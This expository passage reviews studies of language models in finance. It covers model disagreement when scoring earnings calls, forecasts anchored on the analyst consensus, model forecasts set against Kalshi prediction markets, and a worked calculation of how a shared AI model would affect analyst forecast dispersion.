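Models from different companies disagree even about the contents of a document. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven such models the question-and-answer sections of 1,946 earnings calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024. The models scored each call on 13 measures, including optimism, uncertainty and political risk. The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.52. It was 0.85 for the tone of the call but only 0.23 for the fraction of words that gave specific facts.

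That last task should have been the easiest because it only required counting, but the models counted very different numbers of specific facts in the same text, and their word counts ranged from a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it. Using the true word count doubled the correlation to 0.47. In other cases the models applied different definitions. After a Best Buy call that discussed tariffs, OpenAI's model scored political risk at 0.75 and Alibaba's scored it at zero, although both cited the passages on tariffs.

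Human analysts' next forecasts were not significantly more dispersed after calls on which the models disagreed more, although they should have been if some of that disagreement reflected real ambiguity about the company. The models' disagreement also did not significantly predict the error of the consensus, trading volume, volatility or the gap between buying and selling prices. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that much of the disagreement comes from the models themselves.

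This does not contradict the results of Bali and colleagues, who trained every simulated investor to forecast returns and gave each different data. Language models that score the same transcript differ mostly in how they interpret the instructions. Boustanifar and Mansouri also studied only large companies, where disagreement has the least effect on returns, and did not test whether model disagreement predicts later returns.

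Averaging the seven models made the ranking of calls more stable, as it does with human forecasts. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, the rankings averaged 0.84 and the scores themselves 0.72. Ranking stocks by an average of several models is therefore safer than using a fixed cutoff, such as selling every company with a political risk score above 0.5. The models' stated confidence did not predict agreement. When both models in a pair were more confident than usual, the correlation between their scores fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48.

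### Starting from the consensus

A model's forecast can add to the consensus only if it differs for good reasons. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, tested 13 language models on 45,964 quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024. Each model read a report and gave either its own forecast of the next quarter's earnings or only an adjustment to the analysts' mean forecast. The models saw the consensus in both versions, so the versions differed in how strongly the models had to rely on it.

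| | Own forecast | Adjustment to the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts inside the analysts' range | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Average position among the analysts (50 is the middle) | 43.4 | 54.3 |
| Positions of the 13 models | 36.6 to 49.3 | 29.5 to 75.3 |

Starting from the analyst consensus made the forecasts look more like those of professional analysts but made them less accurate. For example, a company might report earnings of $2.30 a share when analysts' forecasts ranged from $1.90 to $2.10, with a mean of $2.00. A model that forecast $2.20 on its own would be outside the analysts' range but 10 cents too low. If it started from the mean and cautiously adjusted to $2.05, it would be inside the range but 25 cents too low.

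The average error clearly rose, with a t-statistic of 9.41, but it is unclear by how much. Wang and colleagues report an increase of 10.798 without giving a unit, although they told the models to adjust the consensus by no more than 3 in either direction. A few companies with extreme earnings per share may dominate the average.

The models also disagreed more when they started from the same consensus, because they adjusted it by different amounts and in different directions.

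Even without the adjustment rule, the strongest models beat the median analyst for a company on only 40% to 43% of reports. These were small models, far less capable than today's leading ones, so the results don't show what AI can do now. In a separate test, the models used the reports to rank companies by their predicted next returns. Adding the analysts' consensus, dispersion and ratings did not improve the rankings, and next-day rankings became slightly worse when the models already had data on the companies' finances. Investors had probably already priced in what the analysts expected.

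### Dissent and debate

Machines also allow a cleaner test of dissent, because researchers can hide the consensus from them. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, asked ten language models to forecast 150 events on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on elections, sports, economic figures and other events. The market price serves as a consensus probability, and the models did not receive it. The table covers forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, that differed from the market's probability by more than 20 percentage points:

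| Market's probability | Forecasts | Share that beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 68 | 80.9% |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 52 | 65.4% |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 19.8% |

The model's disagreement with the market was useful when market prices implied an uncertain outcome, but usually wrong when they implied a nearly certain one. The models also did best soon after a market opened, when few people had traded. The count of 68 forecasts overstates the evidence, because Lee and colleagues forecast each event at up to five times. Averaging two models cut the best model's shortfall against the market by 40%, but no pair beat the market overall.

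All ten models did worse than the market on financial questions, which were Claude's worst category. A typical Kalshi market in the study had only about $35,000 of trading. Large stocks attract far more money and attention, so a model's disagreement with a share price is probably closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

Some trading systems try to use disagreement by having agents with opposing views debate. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Macro Economists in the Machine*, tested this on commodity funds. One agent gave the most weight to inflation, another put more weight on growth and employment, and a third reviewed both proposals and combined them. Every agent received the same seven economic indicators, and the same rules turned their views into a portfolio on 124 weekly dates.

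The agent that combined the views did better than a fixed formula, raising the Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate per unit of risk) by 0.040. The inflation-minded agent alone raised it by 0.044, so debate did not improve on the better of the two. Debate mainly reduced the influence of the growth-minded agent, which had done worse. That helps an investor who cannot know in advance which agent will be right. But the experiment did not test a simple average of the two proposals, so the benefit may have come from averaging rather than debate. The gains were also small, covered only one interest-rate cycle and were not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

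### Whether shared models make analysts alike

If analysts start using the same AI models, their forecasts may move closer together, but direct evidence is scarce. The closest study, *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), examined an AI platform for sell-side analysts and found that it could make forecasts less accurate when analysts had a heavy workload, because it gave them more to read. The paper also cites a survey in which 58% of professional analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research, and only 9% said that it improved their forecasts. If those figures still hold, AI has probably had a limited effect on forecasts so far.

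Analysts who use the same model could also make the same mistakes. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a language model forecasting monthly returns for S&P 500 companies predicted that recent price moves would continue, much as people do. Analysts who relied on that model would all tend to be too optimistic about the same recent winners.

AI traders that run on the same model can still disagree. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, simulated stock markets in which every trader was a language model. In some of them, 20 traders ran on the same model and began with identical portfolios. Across the markets, trading was heavier when the traders' price forecasts differed more, as in Scheinkman and Xiong's theory. Short selling was banned, so the setting would suit a test of Miller's argument, but this result concerns trading volume, not overpricing.

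A calculation shows what a shared model would do to the usual measures. Suppose ten analysts each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Each now publishes the average of their own forecast and the forecast of one AI model, which also has an error variance of 1:

| | Error variance of one analyst | Standard deviation of the forecasts | Error variance of the consensus |
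|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Model's errors unrelated to the analysts' | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Model's errors correlated 0.7 with each analyst's | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

If every analyst moves their forecast halfway toward the same model's forecast, dispersion halves whether or not the model brings independent information. If it does, the consensus becomes more accurate. If the model has learned largely from the same sources as the analysts, each analyst still becomes more accurate, but the consensus becomes less accurate. An investor who looked only at dispersion could not tell which had happened. Companies whose analysts adopted the model earlier would also move into the low-dispersion groups, even if investors disagreed about them as much as before.
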